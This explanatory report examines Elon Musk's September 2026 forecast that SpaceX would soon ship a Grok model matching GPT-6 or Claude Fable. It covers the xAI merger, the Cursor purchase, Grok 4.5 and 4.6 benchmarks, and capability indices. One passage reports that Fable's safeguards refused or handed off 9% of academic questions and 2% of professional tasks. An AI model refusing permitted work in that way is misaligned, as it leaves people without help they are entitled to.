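# Whether SpaceX released a Grok model at the level of GPT-6 or Claude Fable by late 2026

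## What is Grok, and who makes it?

Grok is the family of AI models that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, develops and sells. Many people know it as a chatbot on the social network X, which SpaceX also owns. Programmers and businesses pay to use the models to write software and do office work. SpaceX counted about 117 million monthly users of Grok features at the end of March 2026, up from about 89 million three months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026). SpaceX's strongest AI competitors are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

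On 24 September 2026 Musk said he was cautiously optimistic that SpaceX would have a model at the level of OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable within two to three months. This was easier to take seriously than it would have been a year earlier, because SpaceX had spent heavily on catching up and had already claimed to match an earlier version of Claude Fable.

### From xAI to SpaceX

Grok began at xAI, a startup that Musk ran separately from SpaceX. For about three years, xAI tried to compete with the leading AI companies, including OpenAI, which Musk had co-founded. Bloomberg called the results mixed in *Musk's xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), and noted that Grok's antisemitic answers and sexualized images had overshadowed its technical progress. xAI also had billions of dollars in debt and little revenue, much of which came from Musk's other businesses,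 Bloomberg reported in *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026).

SpaceX announced on 2 February 2026 that it was buying xAI, in a deal that valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*). Musk said the aim was to build data centers in space (Tamsut, 2026, *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI*). The more immediate benefit for Grok was an owner that could fund it. SpaceX's AI segment lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and another $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to the company's prospectus, cited in Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*.

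The unit has changed its name twice since then. On 6 May 2026 Musk announced that xAI would cease to exist as a separate company and become SpaceXAI (Tesla North, *Elon Musk Merges xAI Into SpaceX to Create New 'SpaceXAI' Brand*, 2026). The unit adopted the name on 6 July with a post on X (reproduced in Gizmodo, 2026). In early October Musk agreed to a user's suggestion that SpaceXAI become SpaceXSI. Reuters, in *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026), linked this to President Trump's push to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Later that month SpaceX was recruiting resellers and consultants to a "SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network" (Kovar, *SpaceX Launches Grok AI Partner Program*, 2026). All these names refer to the unit that makes Grok, and some pages still use "xAI".

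SpaceX listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 12 June 2026. The listing was the largest stock market debut in history, raising about $75 billion from the sale of more than 555 million shares at $135 each, and the share price ended the first day at $160.95 (Michigan Public, 2026). The listing mattered to Grok because SpaceX could now make large acquisitions with its highly valued shares instead of cash.

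### Behind in coding

SpaceX most needed to improve Grok at programming, the use for which businesses were paying OpenAI and Anthropic. *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (Bloomberg, April 2026) cited people familiar with the matter who said that some SpaceX engineers had been slow to adopt Grok for technical work because rival tools were more effective. Some xAI staff were writing code with Anthropic's Claude, even though they had good reason to use their employer's own product. These accounts are anonymous and don't show how common the practice was.

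Outside assessments at the time were also unfavorable. Vector Engineering Lab, which publishes a weekly AI newsletter, described Grok 4.3, the spring model, as middling overall and weak at coding and at agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps by itself. SpaceX also had spare computing capacity. Musk said in May that he had been willing to lease Colossus 1, one of the company's large data centers, to Anthropic because Grok's training had already moved to its successor, Colossus 2.

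SpaceX responded by buying Cursor, a popular program for writing software with the help of AI models. In April it got an option to either buy the startup for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for a partnership, according to Stockopedia's *SpaceX locks in $60 billion Cursor deal to close gap with rivals*. It chose to buy on 16 June, four days after its stock market listing, and paid entirely in shares. Fortune (2026) argued that the deal had in theory cost Musk almost nothing, because SpaceX's market value had risen by several times Cursor's price since the listing. The purchase took effect on 14 August, when Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, became a SpaceX subsidiary, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*.

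Cursor brought paying customers, but its data may have been more useful to Grok. SpaceX told investors in its prospectus that developers' coding requests and design decisions could help improve its models. AIxploria's *Grok V9-Medium* describes such data more concretely, as including edits across many files and cases in which a developer accepts, rejects or corrects a model's suggestion. The corrections show what a good programmer wanted and did not get. Public code on the internet mostly lacks them because it shows the finished program without the failed attempts.

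### How a company builds and releases a model

A model like Grok is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces more text, one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Companies charge by the million tokens, and they charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens the customer sends. The function contains a huge number of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is the process of finding good values for them. A model with more parameters can usually learn more from its training, but it costs more to train and run.

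The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. The model predicts each next token in a huge body of text and code, and after each batch of predictions the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the errors. Developers may then train it further on selected material, such as the records from Cursor. The resulting model contains a lot of knowledge but is not yet a useful assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, engineers train it on sample prompts paired with prepared answers, mainly so that it responds in a form people can use, as SiliconANGLE explained in *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug, a program or another model grades each attempt, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make responses like the high-scoring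 ones more likely.

Musk wrote in a post, reproduced by the site Backlist, that V9-Medium, a model with 1.5 trillion parameters, had finished its main training, with a lot of Cursor data in the supplementary run. Fine-tuning was under way, and reinforcement learning would begin within days. According to AIxploria, V9-Medium was three times the size of the model that then answered all Grok users. In SpaceX's later announcements, a new version number can mean a newly pretrained model or more work on the later training stages of an existing one.

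A finished model often goes first to a beta test, in which only selected users can try it. The company can collect complaints and keep adjusting the model during the beta, so early testers' impressions may not hold for the version that everyone else gets. General release means that any paying customer or developer can use the model. The release date can differ between sellers and between regions. SpaceX put Grok 4.6 on sale on 12 August 2026, while Google Cloud's *Grok 4.6* page gives 21 August as the date of general availability on Google Cloud.

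### Grok 4.5

SpaceX released Grok 4.5, the first Grok model trained together with Cursor, on 8 July 2026 (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). The two companies had exchanged data and computing power for the project, Quartz reported, although the purchase was still more than a month from completion. Grok 4.5 is very probably the finished V9-Medium, which would give it 1.5 trillion parameters. The timing and the Cursor data both fit, but SpaceX gave no parameter count at launch.

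In *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026), SpaceXAI presented the model as a tool for coding, agent tasks and knowledge work such as building spreadsheets and slides. The company trained it on tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 chips. The reinforcement learning covered hundreds of thousands of tasks, mostly multi-step software engineering, and a single attempt at a task could run for hours. Customers could use the model in Cursor, in SpaceX's own coding tool Grok Build, and through an API. Those in the European Union were expected to get access later, in mid-July.

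Musk called it "an Opus-class model, but faster, more token-efficient and lower cost". Claude Opus had until recently been Anthropic's top model line, but Claude Fable now ranked above it, so Musk was claiming to match Anthropic's second tier. Axios reported in *Scoop* that SpaceX claimed to outperform some OpenAI and Anthropic models but not the largest and latest, which Musk expected to beat soon.

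SpaceX's own charts partly support the claim. Claude Fable came first in all four of the coding tests they cover, while Grok 4.5 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on two and lower on the other two. The most telling results are from DeepSWE, a software engineering test. On version 1.0, each company ran its model in its own harness (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions), and Grok 4.5 scored 62% to Opus 4.8's roughly 56%. On version 1.1, the testing company DataCurve ran every model in the same harness, and Opus 4.8 rose to 59% while Grok 4.5 fell to 53%. The two versions are not identical, but Fable, GPT-5.5 and Opus all did better on the second and only Grok did worse. Some of Grok's strength at launch probably came from its harness.

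The case for Grok 4.5 was stronger on cost. It cost $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, against $5 and $25 for Opus 4.8. It also used fewer tokens. On the coding test SWE-Bench Pro, SpaceX reported an average of 15,954 output tokens per task for Grok 4.5 and 67,020 for Opus 4.8. At list prices, that is about 10 cents of output per task for Grok and $1.68 for Opus, although Opus solved 69% of the tasks and Grok 65%. OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna was cheaper than Grok for input, at $1, and the same price for output.

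### Grok 4.6 and the claim to have caught up

Grok 4.6 followed five weeks later, on 12 August 2026. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes it as a model for long-running agents and for more ambitious visual and interactive projects, such as turning a rough product idea into a first working application. The price stayed at $2 and $6, and a faster version cost twice as much.

The company attributed the improvement to work after initial pretraining. It gave Grok 4.6 a longer supplementary training run than Grok 4.5 had, using engineering data and material that other models had generated to teach reasoning. It then used Grok 4.5 to write new examples for fine-tuning and automatically filtered out the bad ones. Finally, it trained the model with reinforcement learning on tasks ranging from office work to computer-aided design. SpaceX again did not publish a parameter count.

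This time SpaceX compared Grok with the best models its rivals had on sale. Its main comparison used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which a testing firm of the same name compiles from nine benchmarks. Grok 4.6 scored 61, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and one point behind Claude Fable 5. In *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*, Hall (2026) summed up the company's claim as "Claude Fable 5-level intelligence". SpaceX's full set of scores follows.

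| Test | Grok 4.5 (high) | Grok 4.6 (high) | GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | Claude Fable 5 (max) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 56 | 61 | 61 | 62 |
| GDPVal-AA v2 (professional tasks) | 1526 | 1753 | 1728 | 1741 |
| AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | 1313 | 1577 | 1502 | 1574 |
| Harvey LAB (legal work) | 12.9% | 15.8% | 2.5% | 11.3% |
| APEX-Agents (agent tasks) | 47.1% | 57.5% | 56.7% | 59.2% |
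| CursorBench 3.2 (coding) | 66.7% | 69.9% | 67.2% | 70.5% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 (coding) | 56.6% | 61.3% | 60.6% | 63.6% |
| APEX-SWE (coding) | 53.6% | 56.4% | not given | 58.8% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 (coding) | 54% | 65.9% | 73% | 70% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 (command-line work) | 15.7% | 26% | 34.6% | 34.1% |

"High" and "max" are effort settings, which control how much computation a model may use on a task. Each company defines its own, so the columns are not strictly comparable, and SpaceX chose which tests to show. Even so, Claude Fable 5 scored higher than Grok 4.6 on seven of the ten. Grok's three wins were all in professional and office work, and on AA-Briefcase the margin was three points in more than 1,500. SpaceX had bought Cursor to win in coding, where Grok 4.6 was close to Fable 5 on three tests and clearly behind on DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench. "Fable 5-level" fairly describes Grok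 4.6's composite score but is too generous for its performance on the hardest programming work.

Musk went further, writing on X that Grok 4.6 was "objectively #1 when considering intelligence, speed & cost". *SpaceX Just Unveiled Grok 4.6* (Terzo, 2026) quoted the post along with one by the investor Gavin Baker, who judged Grok 4.6 roughly equal to Fable 5 at an 85% discount. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5 and $30 per million tokens, so SpaceX also had a large price advantage over OpenAI. But Musk's ranking depends on how a buyer weighs the three qualities, and he gave no formula for combining them. A buyer who needed the most capable model regardless of cost would still have chosen Fable 5, based on SpaceX's own table.

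Investors and reporters treated the release as a comeback. The Axios article *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* placed SpaceX back among AI's elite after a long spell in the second tier, but it also quoted John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, who said, "I wouldn't say they've caught up to OpenAI or Anthropic." OpenAI and Anthropic also had more capable models that they had not released to the public.

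Musk was already promoting the next version, Grok 4.7. He said it would arrive in three to four weeks and would "exceed all current models" after further training on a large store of SpaceX's own data. Baker expected it to be a much larger model, trained on the Cursor and SpaceX data from pretraining onwards. Musk's timetable would have meant a release in the first half of September, but SpaceX released Grok 4.7 on 21 September.

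## What did Musk predict on 24 September 2026?

Musk posted the forecast on X on 24 September, three days after SpaceX released Grok 4.7. He was "cautiously optimistic" that SpaceX would have a model at the level of Fable or GPT-6 within two to three months, according to Forbes Italia's *Musk sfida OpenAI e Anthropic* (2026). He did not name the model, give a release date or say how to measure its level.

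This is much weaker than a promise to release a model. "Cautiously optimistic" suggests that Musk thought success more likely than failure, but he gave no probability. He had been more confident in August, when he expected Grok 4.7 to beat every existing model. Six weeks later, customers had Grok 4.7, but Musk was saying it would take another two or three months to match the leading models, so he evidently didn't think Grok 4.7 had done so.

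Earlier in 2026, Musk had claimed that xAI would "catch up this year", which Teslarati took to mean closing a gap of about seven months by the end of December. In his September post, he kept roughly the same deadline and named the models to catch.

Musk posted shortly before a White House state dinner with President Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, were also guests. Musk's posts that Thursday were about speeding up, although Forbes Italia noted that earlier in the month he and Altman had both backed a warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI development needed to slow down.

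Two months from the post was 24 November 2026 and three months is 24 December, so the forecast is still open in early December. On 24 November, *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Ehsan, 2026) relayed a report that Musk had given employees a much gloomier message. The account is second-hand, and chief executives sometimes say such things to make people work harder, but it is still some evidence that SpaceX did not yet have a model to match its rivals.

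### The objection and Musk's answer

One user replied that it was all over for SpaceXAI because Anthropic and OpenAI would have something better in two to three months. Musk answered that SpaceX would keep accelerating. He wrote that its AI effort was only three years old, compared with six years for Anthropic and ten for OpenAI, and that it would take the lead in about six months if its second derivative stayed strong. *马斯克：若保持强劲加速度，SpaceXAI约6个月后就能领跑* (2026), from the Chinese technology site ITHome (IT之家), gives a full account of the exchange. The date for this second forecast is about 24 March 2027.

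In calculus terms, the first derivative of a model's capability is how fast it improves, and the second derivative is how fast that rate of improvement changes. SpaceX could be behind its rivals and improving no faster than they were, and still overtake them if its rate of improvement kept rising and theirs did not.

A simple calculation shows how much Grok would have to speed up to meet Musk's two dates. Suppose that in September Grok and the rival models were all improving by *v* points a month on some scale, and that from then on only Grok sped up, by *a* points per month every month. After *t* months Grok has improved by *vt* + ½*at*² and the rivals by *vt*. Grok draws level with the rivals' newest models when ½*at*² equals the original gap. If that happens at six months, the gap was 18*a*. Grok reaches the rivals' September level sooner, when *vt* + ½*at*² equals the gap. If that happens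 at two and a half months, *a* is about 0.17*v* and the gap was about 3*v*.

In other words, Grok would have started about three months behind and would have to double its rate of improvement by late March, while OpenAI and Anthropic kept theirs constant. Musk gave no such figures, and real progress comes in jumps. But the numbers aren't absurd, and they show the argument's main weakness. If the rivals accelerate as much as SpaceX does, the ½*at*² terms cancel and the gap never closes. To catch up, SpaceX needed a larger second derivative than its rivals, but Musk argued only that its own was strong.

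It was hard to tell from outside whether Grok's progress was accelerating. SpaceX's best evidence was Grok's five-point rise on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index between versions 4.5 and 4.6, but two scores give only one rate of improvement, and at least three are needed to show whether that rate is increasing.

Musk had already used the comparison of ages earlier in the year, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Says He Was Wrong About Anthropic, Calls It AI Leader*. The argument has some force, since a company that gets close to the leaders in a third or half of the time has moved faster on average. But a high average speed over three years doesn't show that the speed is still rising. Latecomers also have an easier task because they can read published research, hire people who have trained such models elsewhere and buy newer chips from the start. SpaceX had also just acquired much of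 its coding expertise with Cursor.

Musk's other reason for confidence was computing power. "Hardware is hard," he wrote, adding that deploying huge amounts of it quickly was even harder and that SpaceX had proved exceptionally good at it. Fortune's *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* (2026) reports that he made the same case to investors in August, comparing SpaceX's advantage in building data centers to the Yankees playing a Little League team. More computing power would let SpaceX train larger models and run more experiments, which could plausibly speed up its progress, but the company also rents a lot of its capacity to competitors.

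### Newton in a toaster

In the same series of remarks, Musk wrote that once a model is far more intelligent than a type of task requires, any further intelligence is pointless. If he is right, a buyer whose tasks both Grok and Claude Fable can easily do can ignore the difference in their scores and compare price and speed.

Grok was much cheaper than Fable. In August, according to the newsletter The Signal, Fable cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, five times Grok 4.6's input price and more than eight times its output price. If each model writes 100,000 tokens to complete a job, the output costs $0.60 with Grok and $5 with Fable. A customer who gets an equally good spreadsheet from both gains nothing by paying the extra $4.40.

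The argument doesn't hold for tasks that neither model does reliably. For example, Grok 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 both failed most of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 3.0, so neither was more capable than that work required. When a model fails such a task, someone has to notice the failure and fix it, and a few minutes of a programmer's time cost more than $4.40. Businesses pay for the most expensive models largely because of work like this.

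I'd also expect a forecast about matching Fable to concern capability, and Musk's toaster does nothing to change that.

Many companies might be better off buying a cheaper, less capable Grok, but it would not be at the level Musk named. InternetUA's *Ілон Маск назвав терміни виходу ШІ рівня GPT-6 і Claude Fable* (2026) took the remark as a sign that SpaceX might focus on speed, scale and complex tasks as well as test results.

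Musk also has a measure of success that is even less related to the forecast. Ehsan described it as revenue per GPU, the type of chip that trains and runs AI models, and suggested that by this measure SpaceX's smartest move might be to help its rivals win. eWeek reported that Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month for computing power through May 2029, although either company could leave with 90 days' notice. SpaceX could therefore do very well from AI even if Grok remained behind its rivals.

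### What it would mean to "have" such a model

SpaceX could be said to have a model once its engineers have finished training it and are using it themselves, once selected outsiders are testing it in beta, or once it is on general release. Musk announced on 28 June that Grok 4.5 had entered beta testing inside SpaceX and Tesla, according to *马斯克：SpaceX计划今年每月发布一个全新的人工智能模型* on the Chinese business site TMTPost (钛媒体), and the public got it only ten days later, on 8 July. The gap between beta and general release could matter much more in December, because Grok 4.8 was still in beta in the latest reports.

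Read literally, the post would be correct if the model merely existed, so Musk could fairly say in December that an unreleased Grok had met his forecast. He had distinguished between having a model and releasing one in July, when he wrote, "No company has released a model as good as Mythos/Fable" (quoted in Zimmermann, 2026, *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*), and added that Anthropic would undoubtedly have the next Mythos, a sister line to Fable, ready soon.

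But nobody outside the company could check that. The comparison would also be unfair, because OpenAI and Anthropic have unreleased models stronger than the ones they sell. General release is the better test of whether SpaceX has caught up. A beta open to independent testers would be weaker but still useful evidence.

### What "level" could mean

The user's objection depended on whether SpaceX had to match its rivals' September models or the ones on sale at the deadline. This matters because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, in November. Musk's answer suggests he meant the September models. He did not dispute that his rivals would have something better in two to three months, and he gave a later date, March, for taking the lead. If he had expected SpaceX to catch the newest models by December while still accelerating, he should have expected it to take the lead almost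 immediately.

It is less clear which version of Fable Musk meant. SpaceX had already claimed in August that Grok 4.6 matched Fable 5, so he must have meant a newer Fable or had a stricter standard for matching it.

A stricter reading of "level" would probably require breadth. Grok 4.6 had beaten Fable 5 on a few office and legal tests while losing on most others, and a company that can choose its tests will nearly always find some it wins. "Level" more naturally describes a model that comes close across coding, agent tasks, reasoning and professional work, with some wins and some losses. Musk also wrote of Fable *or* GPT-6, so matching either would be enough.

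The most reasonable reading of Musk's post is that SpaceX had until 24 December to release a generally available Grok model broadly as capable as the September versions of GPT-6 or Claude Fable. Matching the November versions would be harder and more interesting to customers, but Musk did not commit to that.

### How commentators took it

Some headlines made the forecast sound more certain than it was. Jin (2026), in *SpaceX собирается выпустить ИИ уровня GPT-6 и Claude Fable*, announced that SpaceX was going to release the model in two to three months, but the article itself reported only Musk's cautious optimism that the company could create one. InternetUA was more careful, describing this as Musk's own forecast and not a confirmed launch date. It added that Grok still trailed the best OpenAI and Anthropic models on some benchmarks, and that nobody yet knew the new model's specifications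 or independent test results. Forbes Italia mentioned the forecast alongside Musk's missed predictions about self-driving Teslas and a crewed trip to Mars.

Opinion about Grok was divided before Musk posted. In mid-August Gene Munster, managing partner of the investment firm Deepwater Asset Management, expected Grok to take the lead by January, partly because SpaceX's growing store of engineering data could improve later models, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk May Have a New AI Powerhouse on His Hands* (2026). Munster's forecast was more optimistic than Musk's in September. Less than three weeks after Munster's post, *Musk Loses The AI Race* (McIntyre, 2026) treated the contest as over and argued that Musk's AI ambitions might be hurting SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses.

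## How capable are the GPT-6 and Claude Fable models?

On 24 September, the newest models on sale from the two companies Musk named were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Testers disagreed about which was better. Both companies released stronger models in November, so a Grok model that matched Astra and Fable 5.1 in September would have been behind again by December.

### What was on sale, and when

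Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for general use, on 9 June 2026. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model and had let only a handful of organizations use it, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Customers then lost access because of US government restrictions. The government lifted these on 30 June, and Anthropic restored the model worldwide the next day, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

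*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards, which pass many questions about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker Claude Opus model. Anyone can buy Fable, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. Musk named Fable, so the fair comparison for Grok is Fable with its safeguards.

Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were both released by early September. The newsletter *Claude Fable and Mythos trim the verbiage* reported that Anthropic had made Fable 5.1 generally available. Reviewers were already comparing other models to it when GPT-6 Astra launched. On 9 September, Jozefiak (2026) wrote in *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex* that Astra had come out the week before. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company first gave the model to a limited set of organizations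 and promised it to ChatGPT subscribers and developers within days. Jozefiak, an ordinary subscriber, already had it, so Astra was on sale by the time Musk posted. Both models cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after it fell short of company standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI's next Astra release was GPT-6.2 in mid-November. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

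### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the number of benchmarks at more than 40. A plain average of the results would mislead, because no model takes every test and some tests are much harder than others. Epoch instead fits a statistical model in which the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

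σ(*α*_b (*C*_m − *D*_b)).

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, *α* is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch fits these values to all the known results at once, and *C* is the model's index score. The scale has arbitrary units and no maximum. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

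*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported on 23 October that GPT-6 Astra scored 169 and Fable 5.1 scored 166. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that Epoch had earlier given them 166 and 164. Epoch re-estimates every score as results come in, so a model's score can change by two or three points after its release. Comparing a Grok score from one month with an Astra score from another could therefore be misleading.

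A single score also doesn't show which tasks a model is best at. Lee's breakdown gives GPT-6 Astra a record 170 for mathematics but only 164 for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167. But which model was the better programmer in September depended on the coding tests used. OpenAI reported that Astra beat Fable 5.1 by 74.1% to 67.4% on the coding test DeepSWE 1.1, and Anthropic later published coding results that also favored Astra.

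The index separates models less well on tests they have nearly mastered. GPT-6 Astra solved about 98% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, so a much better model would gain only a point or two. According to Aigazine, Epoch also takes each model's best result across all its settings, so a model gets full credit for an answer even if it needs hours of expensive computation.

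### Turning points into months

The best score on Epoch's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI got this figure by fitting a straight line through the scores of the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release, up to Fable 5 in June 2026. Dividing a gap in points by 14 converts it to years.

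Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174, according to Epoch's newsletter of 11 November. That is 5 points above GPT-6 Astra. At the usual pace of 14 points a year, the leading companies would have needed a little over four months to make that gain, but they took about two.

The conversion from points to time is rough. Epoch gives Fable 5 a score of 162.5, with a 90% range of 159.3 to 165.8, or about three points either way. If two models had independent errors of that size, a measured gap of 5 points could reflect a true gap of about 0.5 to 9.5 points, or two weeks to eight months. The errors probably aren't independent, because the models are scored on many of the same tests, and this would narrow the range somewhat. Even so, a difference of one or two points is weak evidence that one model is more capable.

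Epoch AI found that the top score rose almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before. Models without long reasoning improved by about 6 points a year, and at that pace the same 5 points would take ten months to gain. If progress has sped up again since the summer, 14 points a year is too low and the gap is shorter than four months.

The 14 points describe the record score, which several companies have taken turns setting. They can be used to estimate how long ago the leaders were at a given level, but a company 5 points behind may need much more or less time than that to catch up, because it might have a large new model almost ready or might have run out of easy improvements.

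### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis uses a simpler method, running each model through the same nine sets of tests and taking a weighted average of the results. Several of the tests, described in its review of Fable 5, cover professional work tasks, programming at the command line, customer service with software tools, very hard academic questions, and factual knowledge, including whether a model makes things up when it doesn't know the answer (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Because every model takes the same tests, the scores are easier to compare than Epoch's. But with only nine sets, one unusual result can noticeably change a model's overall score.

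On version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 and Fable 5.1 scored 65.7, whereas Epoch's index ranked Astra higher. OpenAI published the Artificial Analysis scores in its launch table for Astra, even though they were unflattering. Astra was only 0.3 points above OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and level with the 61 that SpaceX had reported for Grok 4.6 in August. Anyone who relied on Artificial Analysis alone could have argued that SpaceX had matched GPT-6 before Musk predicted that it would. I doubt many people who had used both models would have agreed, because Astra was further ahead of Sol on other tests. It led Sol by 4 points on Epoch's index, in Lee's figures, and solved 57.9% of Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, compared with Sol's 37.3%.

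Artificial Analysis also changes its tests from time to time, and scores from different versions aren't comparable. Improvado, a marketing software company, reported that Artificial Analysis had Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 53. In November, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) gave Fable 5.2's leading score as 65. That is slightly lower than Fable 5.1's 65.7, but nearly everything else known about Fable 5.2 contradicts the idea that it is a worse model. The lower score is probably due to a change in the test version.

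Neither index's headline score includes cost or speed. O'Shei calculated from the firm's measurements that Fable 5.2, which ranked first, wrote 275 million tokens over the nine sets of tests, almost four times the median for competing systems. Each task took an average of 45 minutes and cost an average of $26.54. O'Shei concluded that the model suits work that can run overnight, and that developers should send it only tasks that cheaper models can't do.

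The safeguards also affect the scores. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, it refused 9% of the academic questions or handed them to an older model, but still came first on that test. It refused or handed off 2% of the professional work tasks. Mythos might have done slightly better, but most customers can't buy it.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can learn something new. It consists of environments like simple video games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends partly on how many actions the player needs compared with people, which means a model can't do well by trying everything. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1%.

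In September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. It quoted Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying the model had used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But OpenAI ran the test in its own harness and changed two settings from the standard setup. It said the changes better matched real-world use and did not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI agents, agreed that such a setup can be fair if the product normally keeps its reasoning from one step to the next. But it objected that OpenAI's chart compared Astra with older models that had run under less favorable conditions.

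GPT-6.2 Astra's November score depended heavily on the test setup. It scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to the foundation's figures, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Fable 5.2 did better than Astra on the standard setup, scoring 79% (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*).

Only a standard ARC-AGI-3 score would be much use for judging a new Grok, and OpenAI's launch table doesn't include one for the original GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark is therefore a poor test of whether SpaceX reached the September level, but a good test of whether it reached the November level.

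### The Remote Labor Index and other real work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on projects that clients paid freelancers to do, whereas most benchmarks use tasks that a program can grade. The score is the percentage of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The projects include architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis, and the agent must complete each one alone. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reported that the top score had risen from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Fable 5 set the July record, scoring about twice as high as Claude Opus 4.8 (8.3%).

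The September models did only a little better. Fable 5.1 completed 17.9% of projects to the required standard and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Fable 5.2 completed 41.3%, about twice GPT-6 Astra's score. This may understate the difference, because Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 at "high" effort and most other models at their maximum. Fable 5.2 still failed on more than half the projects, so a customer who needed a finished building plan or animation would want a person to check it.

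Epoch made a smaller test from its own office work. It gave six models one attempt at each of 11 tasks, such as designing a chart or planning an experiment, with about as much background information as a new employee would get. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 tied for first with an average score of 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Models did best at coding and data analysis and worst at open-ended work that required judgment. Epoch repeated the exercise in November with the two newest models. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither met Epoch's standard for employees. Eleven tasks from one research group are too few to rank models with similar scores, but they show that a model could match the leaders in 2026 and still be unreliable at much of an ordinary office job.

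Hong, Burnham and Bye suggest two reasons why benchmark scores overstate how useful models are: benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train their models specifically to do well on them.

### How far the bar rose by December

Anthropic's launch table for Fable 5.2 also includes both September models, so it shows fairly directly how much the best public models improved. These are nine of its tests.

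| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | 42.8% | 32.4% | 49.1% |
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | 65.5% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 41.4% | 31.4% | 51.4% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (research tasks) | 68.1% | 52.6% | 74.6% |
| OSWorld 2.1 (operating a computer) | 79.5% | 83.5% | 89.3% |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 (long office projects) | 52.0% | 61.5% | 66.1% |
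| Remote Labor Index (freelance projects) | 20.8% | 17.9% | 41.3% |
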